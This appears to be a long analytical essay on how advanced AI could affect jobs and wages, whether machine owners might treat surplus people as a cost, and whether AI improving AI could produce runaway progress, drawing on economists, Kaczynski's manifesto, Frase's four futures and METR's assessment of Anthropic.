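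Some of their evidence quickly became outdated. When they wrote, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16%, compared with 62% for the average person. Top scores have since risen well above 16%. Their point about cost has held up better, since a machine that can do a job may still cost more than paying a person to do it.

### Work that needs judgment

Restrepo assumes that machines will learn to do everything. Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more optimistic about people's prospects when he debated the future of jobs with Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2026. He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value", as quoted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. He argued that technology creates new expertise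 and new work, as well as automating and complementing what people already do.

Skills can keep some economic value and still pay badly. The economist Alex Imas summarises Autor and Thompson's explanation in *What will be scarce?* (2026). When accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, the remaining work became more specialised, so wages rose but fewer people qualified for the jobs. Inventory systems took over the hard parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it, and employment grew while wages fell. Autor and Thompson also consider the possibility that AI will make human expertise worthless. Korinek and Suh give a reason to take this possibility seriously when they argue that a machine that had mastered every mental step could also do any new job.

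In a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan described in more detail what people would do. He divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI speeds up the writing, but that was only about a third of the work, so a 30-day project would still take about 20 days even if AI wrote the code instantly. Narayanan thinks the deciding and delivering may even be growing, and he compared the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

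He also argued that cheaper work creates more demand. Programming tools have become far more productive since the days of machine code, and the number of software engineers has grown roughly 10,000-fold. Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically. Machine translation was close to human quality almost as long ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

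In all these cases, people still had a part of the job that machines couldn't do well enough. Restrepo lists decision-making as a possible bottleneck, which machines would eventually take over. Narayanan's best evidence that people will keep making decisions for now is about AI's reliability. An AI agent that gets 70% of tasks right might succeed every time on the same 70%, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He therefore expects people to spend less time building things and more time evaluating them.

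If reliability catches up, the case for keeping people in charge will depend more on law and politics than on economics. Narayanan thinks it would be dystopian for AI to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the AI behaved well, and he wants policy to prevent it. Such laws could preserve some jobs indefinitely, but not necessarily many, because one person can sign off the work of many machines. He offers his account as a guide to the next decade or two and allows that human control might become impossible in the distant future.

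### Customers who want a person

Some work might stay human because customers value the person as well as the result. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this the relational sector. It includes performers, craftspeople, teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and waiters. He mentions Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

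The relational sector could grow because people spend differently as they get richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. He expects AI to make manufactured goods and routine services cheap in the same way, leaving people with more to spend in the relational sector.

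His own experiments suggest why machines might not be able to compete. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Bidders seem to have assumed that AI could always make another. The experiment shows that who made something can affect its price, but it is little evidence about nurses or teachers, whom people don't value for being exclusive.

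Imas also points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and that rich households spend disproportionately on them. But many of those people have jobs because no machine can do the work yet. To find out how many customers would pay extra for a person, researchers would have to offer them an equally good automated service. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected that data. Even the relevant jobs are hard to identify. A doctor might leave the tests, diagnosis and insurance forms to machines and still earn a living by telling patients what is wrong and supporting them, if patients would pay more for a person to do that.

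Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond machines, because "quantity has a quality all its own". He imagines an AI that performs like the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. It might use an enormous amount of compute, but he asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. On this view, a job that requires empathy is more expensive to automate but can still be automated.

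This answer is convincing when the customer mainly wants to get better. It works less well for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues note, spectators pay partly to see human struggle and achievement, so a robot could outrun every sprinter without replacing them. Imas uses the same point to distinguish people from horses. Farmers did not care what pulled the plough, but replacing a person can make the service itself less valuable. If no amount of compute can make up for the missing person, Restrepo's ceiling on wages no longer applies, and pay could rise as customers get richer.

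Trammell doubts that a taste for human company will keep much of the economy's spending going to human workers. In the Forethought essay, he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 observing that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. They might have predicted that a richer Mongolia would eventually spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because rivals kept inventing new drinks. Advanced AI could invent new goods much faster than people have.

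Imas replies that he is predicting where people will work, and that labour's share of income may well fall. The two positions are closer than they look, because a small share of a much larger economy can still be a large sum. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national output. If output grew a thousandfold and performers kept a share of 0.6%, they would earn about six times today's entire American output. Trammell warns that most of that could go to a few stars. His taxi example suggests a greater threat to ordinary wages, because customers may refuse human services that take up their time, even when those services are free.

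People who serve one another also need customers with money. Patel observed that a barista's customers will spend part of their income on goods from automated factories, but the factories' machines won't buy coffee. Money therefore leaves the human economy unless the machines' owners spend it there or pass it on. Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries, where growing incomes could pay for the change. He is more worried about poorer countries whose economies depend on making goods for rich ones, because AI may soon make those goods more cheaply.

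## The case that owners of robots would see surplus people as a cost

If people can no longer earn a living, their fate depends on what they own and what the owners of the machines choose to do. The bleakest forecast, whose best-known version comes from a terrorist's manifesto, is that the owners would regard everyone else as an expense and get rid of them.

### The manifesto and its readers

Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematician who gave up an assistant professorship at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in Montana. Over 17 years, according to the FBI, he mailed or delivered bombs that killed three people and injured 24. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski sent two newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto in 1995 and threatened to step up the killings unless they published it. The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September, jointly with the New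 York Times. His brother recognised the writing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April.

A few paragraphs of the manifesto suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. If people let the machines make their own decisions, Kaczynski expected a slow drift into dependence, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people kept control, a tiny elite would run all the large systems. It would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and no need for their work, so the masses would be "a useless burden on the system". He described what three kinds of elite might do:

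- A ruthless elite might simply kill most of humanity.
- A humane elite might use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until the masses died out.
- A soft-hearted elite would meet everyone's physical needs, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Life would have so little purpose that the elite would also have to alter people's minds or bodies to keep them content. They might be happy, Kaczynski wrote, but they would have "the status of domestic animals".

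Kaczynski did not say what the burden would cost or why the members of the elite would agree on what to do about it. He also had a reason to make every outcome look bad, because his manifesto calls for the destruction of industrial society. In another of its scenarios, people wait on one another's tables and make one another handicrafts, which resembles the relational sector that Imas hopes for. Kaczynski called that contemptible. He objected to the loss of freedom and purpose at least as much as the loss of income.

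Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), quoted the passage at length and named its author only at the end. He was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with, but believed the gains from technology were worth the risks. He also thought it was too late to return to nature, because there was too little nature left and there were too many people. His hope that people would merge with machines doesn't address the problem of Kaczynski's elite, since somebody would own the technology.

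Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a preprint that Kurzweil gave him and brought it to a much wider audience in *Wired* magazine. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the attacks murderous and criminally insane, but he still saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it. He was right to separate the reasoning from the attacks, because neither an author's crimes nor the interest of well-known technologists determines whether an argument is correct.

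Most of Joy's essay is about a different danger, robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that can copy themselves. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Joy never examined whether an elite would gain anything by getting rid of people.

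### Frase's four futures

The left-wing writer Peter Frase examined this possibility in *Four Futures*, a 2011 article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that he expanded into a book in 2016. He assumed that the economy no longer needs any human labour. In his account, what happens next depends on whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether people are equals or ruled by an elite.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
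|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they need and work only at what they enjoy | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge a fee whenever a machine makes something |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism: everyone receives a ration of energy and materials | Exterminism: the rich keep the resources and abandon or kill everyone else |

Frase took the word "exterminism" from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it during the Cold War. Employers and workers have always fought over pay, but each needed the other. Once employers have robots, the poor are, in Frase's words, "merely a danger and an inconvenience" (quoted in Szetela, 2020). The rich could buy them off with welfare payments, but Frase thought concessions would encourage further demands. They could retreat behind walls and drones, but the walls might one day fail, so the remaining option is to kill the people outside.

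This argument depends on scarcity, which makes buying people off expensive. In an interview with Karlin, in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Frase explained that rentism, in which owners charge for access, works only if the machines can produce almost unlimited amounts. If goods are scarce, giving everyone a decent life might lower the elite's standard of living. Owners might fear a revolt in either case, but under abundance they could placate people with goods they would hardly miss.

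Frase's futures are ideal types, societies deliberately simplified to show how one feature works. He compared them to the purely capitalist economy that Marx analysed, which never existed. He gave no probabilities and, according to Szetela, expected the real future to mix all four. He told Karlin that many readers found exterminism the most plausible, but that none of the futures was inevitable. The grid therefore describes the conditions under which an elite would find killing attractive, but it is not evidence that those conditions will arise.

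In a review excerpted on P2P Foundation's *Four Futures* page, Anthony Galluzzo objected that Frase takes total automation for granted and too easily links it with abundance. Galluzzo expects the machines needed for total automation to use far more energy and materials than industry does now. If he is right, total automation would make resources scarcer, but the shortages would also make it harder to achieve.

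### The useless class and the four-class society

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the phrase "useless class" in his book *Homo Deus* (2016). He meant people who are unemployable because algorithms do everything they could do. He argued that states in the industrial age had good reason to keep ordinary people healthy and educated, since they needed millions of them for factories and armies. If machines replace both workers and soldiers, that reason disappears. Harari offered this as a possibility, and suggested that drugs and computer games might occupy people with nothing to do.

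The economist Branko Milanović described in more detail what such a society could look like. Milanović, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* (2026), divides it into four classes:

| Class | How its members live |
|---|---|
| Techno-lords | Extraordinary wealth from owning AI; possibly thousands of people |
| The "homoploutic" | High pay as well as high income from capital; about 3% of Americans now, perhaps more later |
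| Service workers | Low to moderate wages, in work AI can't yet do |
| Surplus population | No work; a minimal lifetime benefit and cheap streamed entertainment |

There would be no real middle class, because the service workers would earn little and could fall into the surplus population at any time. Milanović thinks the resulting social pyramid would resemble those of pre-industrial societies. He also thinks the surplus population would become a political problem if it reached about 15 or 20% of the labour force, because its members would be discontented and have plenty of time to plot rebellions. Former capitalists whose businesses AI had made worthless might join them.

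Milanović's techno-lords see surplus people as a cost but keep paying to support them, as Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite would, though out of fear as much as kindness. His sketch also weakens the idea of a united elite with one plan, because he expects some techno-lords to lead the discontented against their rivals. He compares them to the factions that brought down the Roman republic and the oligarchs who fought one another in post-communist Russia.

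### What the scenario assumes

For owners to abandon or kill people because they have become a cost, all of the following would have to be true:

- The owners don't need other people as workers.
- They don't need them as customers.
- They don't need them as soldiers or police.
- Supporting people uses up resources that the owners want for something else.
- Nothing else restrains the owners, such as law, elections, conscience or other owners.

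The scenario also assumes that the owners and the surplus people are different groups. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, suggests giving every citizen shares in the leading AI companies and barring them from selling those shares. People with enough shares would be owners themselves, even if nobody would hire them.

Low wages alone don't make a person a burden to an owner of robots. In Restrepo's model, people always add something to output, so an owner would lose by getting rid of them unless they used up more than they produced. In the earlier example, a worker earns $20 a day and needs land that rents for about $1,000 a day. An owner who had to provide that land would be about $980 a day better off without the worker. If the land still rented for $2, the same worker would more than cover the cost.

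### Whether owners need customers

A common objection is that owners need the public to buy what the machines make. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, developed this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Workers are also consumers. A firm that replaces its own workers saves their wages and loses hardly any sales, since they spent most of their pay elsewhere. But if every firm does the same, their customers have no money, and the firms lose the profits that made automation worthwhile. The Chinese economist Cai Fang, in his 2026 account of an "economic singularity", likewise described the displacement of workers as holding back growth.

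Frase found the same problem in rentism. People without jobs can't pay licence fees, so owners as a group would benefit if someone taxed profits and gave the money to consumers. But each owner would prefer the others to pay. He also doubted that enough new jobs would appear for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, because machines could take over much of that work too.

Milanović, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, reached a similar result from two theories. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates the surplus from which profits come. Suppose a firm spends $90 on machines and materials and $10 on wages, and its workers create a surplus of $10. Its rate of profit is $10 on $100, or 10%. If it spends $99 on machines and materials and $1 on wages, and each dollar of wages still yields a dollar of surplus, the rate is 1%. With no workers, profit is zero. Profit also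 disappears in mainstream economics, but because nobody earns a wage to buy the output. Milanović concluded that a fully automated economy could not remain capitalist without huge redistribution. He instead expects growth in work that customers prefer people to do.

The Marxist version is circular because it starts from the premise that machines cannot produce a surplus. A factory without workers makes a profit, in the ordinary sense, whenever it sells its goods for more than they cost to make.

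The mainstream version leaves out that owners would receive the money once paid as wages. Suppose an economy sells $100 billion of goods a year and pays $60 billion to workers and $40 billion to owners. If machines replace all the workers, the owners receive the whole $100 billion. They may not want any more bread, but they can buy mansions, rockets, medical research and more robots, often from one another. As Ricardo expected, producers switch to making what the owners buy, so bakeries close and robot factories expand while total sales stay at $100 billion. Korinek and Suh's simulated economies keep growing after wages collapse because owners go on investing in new machines.

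This reply requires owners to spend or invest what they receive. If they save $30 billion a year while firms want to invest only $20 billion, $10 billion of goods go unsold, and firms cut production. That could easily happen during a rapid transition, when nobody yet knows what a few rich customers will want and firms can't immediately switch to making it. Ford's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slumps during the transition, and it explains why supermarkets and carmakers might lobby for a basic income, but it doesn't show that the economy would permanently need mass consumption. Ford acknowledged that industry might eventually adapt to serving only a wealthy elite, and he considered this perhaps the most frightening outcome.

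Even when owners want customers, they gain nothing as a group by paying people to buy from them. A shopkeeper who hands each passer-by $10 to spend in the shop ends up with the same money and fewer goods. The shopkeeper avoids a loss only if the goods would otherwise have gone to waste, as they might in a slump.

One lasting advantage of large markets for owners is that customers share fixed costs. Developing a $2 billion medicine costs $2 per buyer if a billion people buy it, but $200,000 per buyer if only 10,000 owners do. Losing the mass market would make some things more expensive, but very rich owners could still afford them, and AI that did the research would lower development costs.

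Frase asked why owners who could make anything would bother to sell to the public. His first answer is that perhaps no single owner would hold enough licences to make everything, so each would need income to pay the others. But owners could get this income by trading among themselves. His second answer is that the rich enjoy power over people and might hire huge numbers of servants as a mark of status, even though robots could do the work. This gives owners a reason to keep some people alive even if they don't need customers, but it depends on the owners' tastes, and they might want far fewer servants than there are people.

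### Soldiers and police

Every ruler has depended on soldiers and police, who can demand better pay, refuse to fire on a crowd or seize power themselves. Guards with poor relatives are especially unreliable in a campaign against the poor. Frase calls this work "guard labor", a term from the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev, and suggests that surveillance drones could do some of it. If machines could do all of it, owners would no longer need anyone to obey them, and ordinary people would lose a form of power that does not depend on their wages.

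AI that can replace office workers might not be able to replace soldiers. To do without human soldiers, an elite would need machines that can patrol a city, guard a power station and repair one another without human crews. If AI could do most paid work ten years before such machines existed, surplus people could still threaten the owners during those years, and the owners would still depend on human guards. Governments might use that time to redistribute ownership, or owners might use it to prepare. The scenario requires the owners to keep control until the robot guards are ready.

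Robot soldiers would also make owners more dangerous to one another. A techno-lord who can't be sure of defeating a rival may be unable to do as he likes with the people in that rival's territory. But a human crowd would be a less useful ally against an army of machines, which weakens Milanović's expectation that ambitious techno-lords would lead discontented people.

### What keeping people alive would cost

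If a basic living cost $5,000 a year for each of eight billion people, supporting everyone would cost $40 trillion, or 40% of a world output of $100 trillion. Owners might well resent paying that much. If output grew tenfold and a basic living cost the same, the share would fall to 4%, and with hundredfold growth it would fall to 0.4%. If owners then received all the output in equal shares, eight in every thousand could support everyone with half their income.

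This calculation works for clothes, medicines and anything else that machines can make more of. It is less reassuring for land, whose price rises as the economy grows. Suppose people need a quarter of all land for homes and food, and robot owners want it for solar panels and data centres. In the earlier formula, where land has an exponent of 0.1, giving up that quarter lowers the machine economy's output by 2.8%, however large that economy is. The loss would be 13% if the exponent were 0.5, and 25% if nothing could substitute for land.

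So the cost of leaving people alone could range from trivial to substantial, depending on how easily machines can do without the land and energy that people use. Frase's exterminism requires either a cost near the top of that range or owners who are unwilling to accept even a small loss. Most people do not consider killing to avoid an expense of 3% of their income, but an owner who wanted as many computers as the planet could hold, or who was racing a rival for military power, might consider it.

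### Neglect, confinement and killing

Owners could let surplus people die through neglect, without planning to or hating them. Joy quotes a passage in which Moravec imagines robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space. They push up prices until people can't afford the necessities of life and die out, though none of the companies intends this. Moravec added that governments could prevent it, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people. Frase similarly told Karlin that exterminism might come about through "malign neglect", as people died from wars over resources, disasters and untreated epidemics. Neglect would be fatal only if people had also lost the land and tools they could use to support themselves.

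Owners would need a stronger motive to confine people, because walls, guards and camps cost money. They would have to fear the people outside or want their land. In Frase's account, the rich also confine themselves, in gated communities and on private islands. If owners feared revolt but had plenty of resources, Milanović's minimal benefit might prevent it for less than a prison system would cost.

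Kaczynski's humane elite would lower the birth rate, but this would free up very few resources for a long time. If women had an average of 1.4 children, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the one before. Starting from eight billion people, about 140 million would remain after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. An elite that chose this method would have to support everybody already alive, so it could not be in a hurry for the resources. Many countries have reached low birth rates because couples chose smaller families, so low birth rates are not evidence of such a plan.

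Killing is the hardest outcome to explain by cost alone, because owners who only wanted to save money could stop paying for people. Killing them would make sense to the owners only if people left to themselves were a serious threat, or held land and energy that the owners wanted immediately. It would also provoke resistance from people with nothing left to lose, and perhaps from other owners and states. But a single owner with enough weapons might be able to do it without the other owners' agreement, unless someone equally powerful was willing to stop him.

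## Whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway progress

The time people would have to respond to any of these outcomes depends on whether AI progress runs away. If each generation of machines designed a better one in less time than the last, AI could go from helping with office work to doing all of it within a few years. Governments would have little chance to spread ownership, and workers would have little chance to save or retrain. If progress stayed steady, the same change could take decades.

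### Good's argument in steps

Good took only a few sentences to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out what the argument needs. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. People will build a machine about as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards, by extending the same methods, they will build one that is more intelligent than any person.
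3. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself.
4. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
5. Repeating this leads to superintelligence, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent runaway progress. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres could together form a loop of improvement, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

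The fourth step is the one that needs proof. Suppose the first machine to surpass people is 10% better than they are, its successor is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the third step requires, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than people.

The fourth step also omits how long each generation takes. If every generation is 10% better than the last, fifty generations multiply ability by 117. That would be an upheaval if each generation took a week, but the same gain would take half a century if each took a year.

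### A race between harder problems and more researchers

Economists now analyze the fourth step in terms of two opposing effects. Research gets harder as knowledge grows, because people find the easier ideas first, but better AI supplies more research effort. Progress accelerates only if the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers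 finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The same contest takes longer if the first doubling of ability takes 12 months. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings would take, depending on how long each one takes compared with the one before.

| Doublings completed | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes as long as the last | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
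|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 39 | 120 | 312 |
| All of them | 40 | never | never |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. They take just over three years in the first case and 26 years in the last. In the first case, each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before (12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on), so even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40, months in total. As in any Type II explosion, the pattern would have to end before then.

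Eth and Davidson express the balance as r, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. They count software as having doubled when it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. With fixed hardware, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings come at a steady pace when r = 1. Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before when r is about 2.1, and 1.2 times as long when r is about 0.8.

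Progress can still be fast when r is below one. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. Workers and governments might not be able to tell this from true runaway progress until afterwards.

### Estimates of the return to AI research

Nobody can measure r for research done by AI alone, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from records of human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew, relying mostly on work by Epoch AI.

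| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.82 times |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 times |

Their best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. They raised it above the image-recognition figure because efficiency measurements leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, each of which might double r. Most of the estimates are above one, but the range for image recognition, the field they consider most relevant, extends both below and above one, so progress could either fizzle out or run away.

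These figures may be too high, because the researchers also got more computing power every year. If the added computing power produced much of the improvement, the same researchers would have achieved less with fixed hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link in the loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. Existing knowledge also directly affects how quickly researchers find new ideas, and this effect is added to the loop's.

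Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.5% faster. Multiplying these gives the loop a strength of 0.4. If existing knowledge adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below one, so progress slows unless companies keep adding staff or computers. If AI became twice as useful in research, the loop's strength would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.3, and progress would accelerate without extra staff or computers. So full automation is not enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good assumed, and it isn't strictly necessary either.

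Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation with real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, but the gain per point had been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

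### The complexity brake and the burden of proof

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows science, because the more researchers learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be hopelessly complex, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. This reply is weak because a genome doesn't describe everything that growth and experience add to a brain.

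A bigger problem for Allen and Greaves is that they expected human-level AI to require a deep understanding of human thought, but developers built language models without one. The brake could still slow AI research itself. It would then be the first of the two effects in the model, and r determines whether it outweighs the second.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth that keeps accelerating over many doublings would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires very strong evidence. He points out that good ideas usually get harder to find. One study found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

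That 18-fold rise is weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks, because it amounts to about four doublings of research effort. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort, which is far above the threshold of one. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, of five to seven, for computing power per dollar, though they warn that mass production and factory experience inflate them. Chip making did not run away because chips could not do the research and companies had to hire more people, but AI might be able to do the research that improves it.

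Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the technology behind it. For example, computing power has grown exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. But each 400-point rise in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. Any argument of this kind depends on the scale used. For runaway progress, the relevant scale is how much the machine adds to research, which r is meant to capture.

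His demand for evidence is harder to answer. The estimates of r come from the past, and r must eventually fall because any software can do only so much on a given computer. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to that limit as a separate quantity in their model of a software explosion. Eth and Davidson think software is still far from the limit. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest AI models in early 2025. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a hundredfold gain, or nearly seven doublings. But they assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. On Restrepo's high estimate of 10¹⁸, the brain uses more computation than training those models did, so the comparison no longer shows any room for improvement.

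### Whether researchers can make up for missing computers

AI researchers test most ideas by training a model and seeing whether it improves. If automation supplied a million more researchers but no more computers, most of them would be waiting for a machine. The damage this would do depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If the two start out equally important, a thousandfold rise in research labour with fixed compute has these effects:

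| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | about 270 times |

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research, using the staff and computing budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model the two were good substitutes, so runaway progress was possible even without more hardware. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour and compute became complements, and a lack of compute would hold back progress.

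The dispute depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They add that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that abundant automated researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop failing runs early and analyse every result thoroughly. But they concede that if the best models keep growing, small experiments may stop being informative. Training a new generation can also take months, so a loop that depended on full training runs could not speed up much until the runs got shorter.

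### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about a real feedback loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

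On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up that remained in October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

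The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks. Outsiders can check the 1.9 against other public data, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to keep it from competitors.

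A change of method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Since training compute did not speed up, software must have improved two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in the middle row of the table above, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity, so labour must have become four to nine times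 as productive. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes an even larger increase. She estimates a speed-up of about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

That agreement is weaker support than it appears. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

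If Cotra's reasoning is right, the finding counts against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two start out equally important, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so software progress two to three times as fast would be hard to explain.

Cotra also suggests that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, but this requires the acceleration to compound. One year at double speed doesn't show that it will, because a company that had sped up only once would produce the same figure as one in the first year of runaway progress. To tell the two apart, METR would need to see the pace rise again by more than growth in staff and compute could explain. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent such a rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards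 Potential RSI in 2027*, treats that as a warning that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company wrote in its S-1, the document a business files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had done so.

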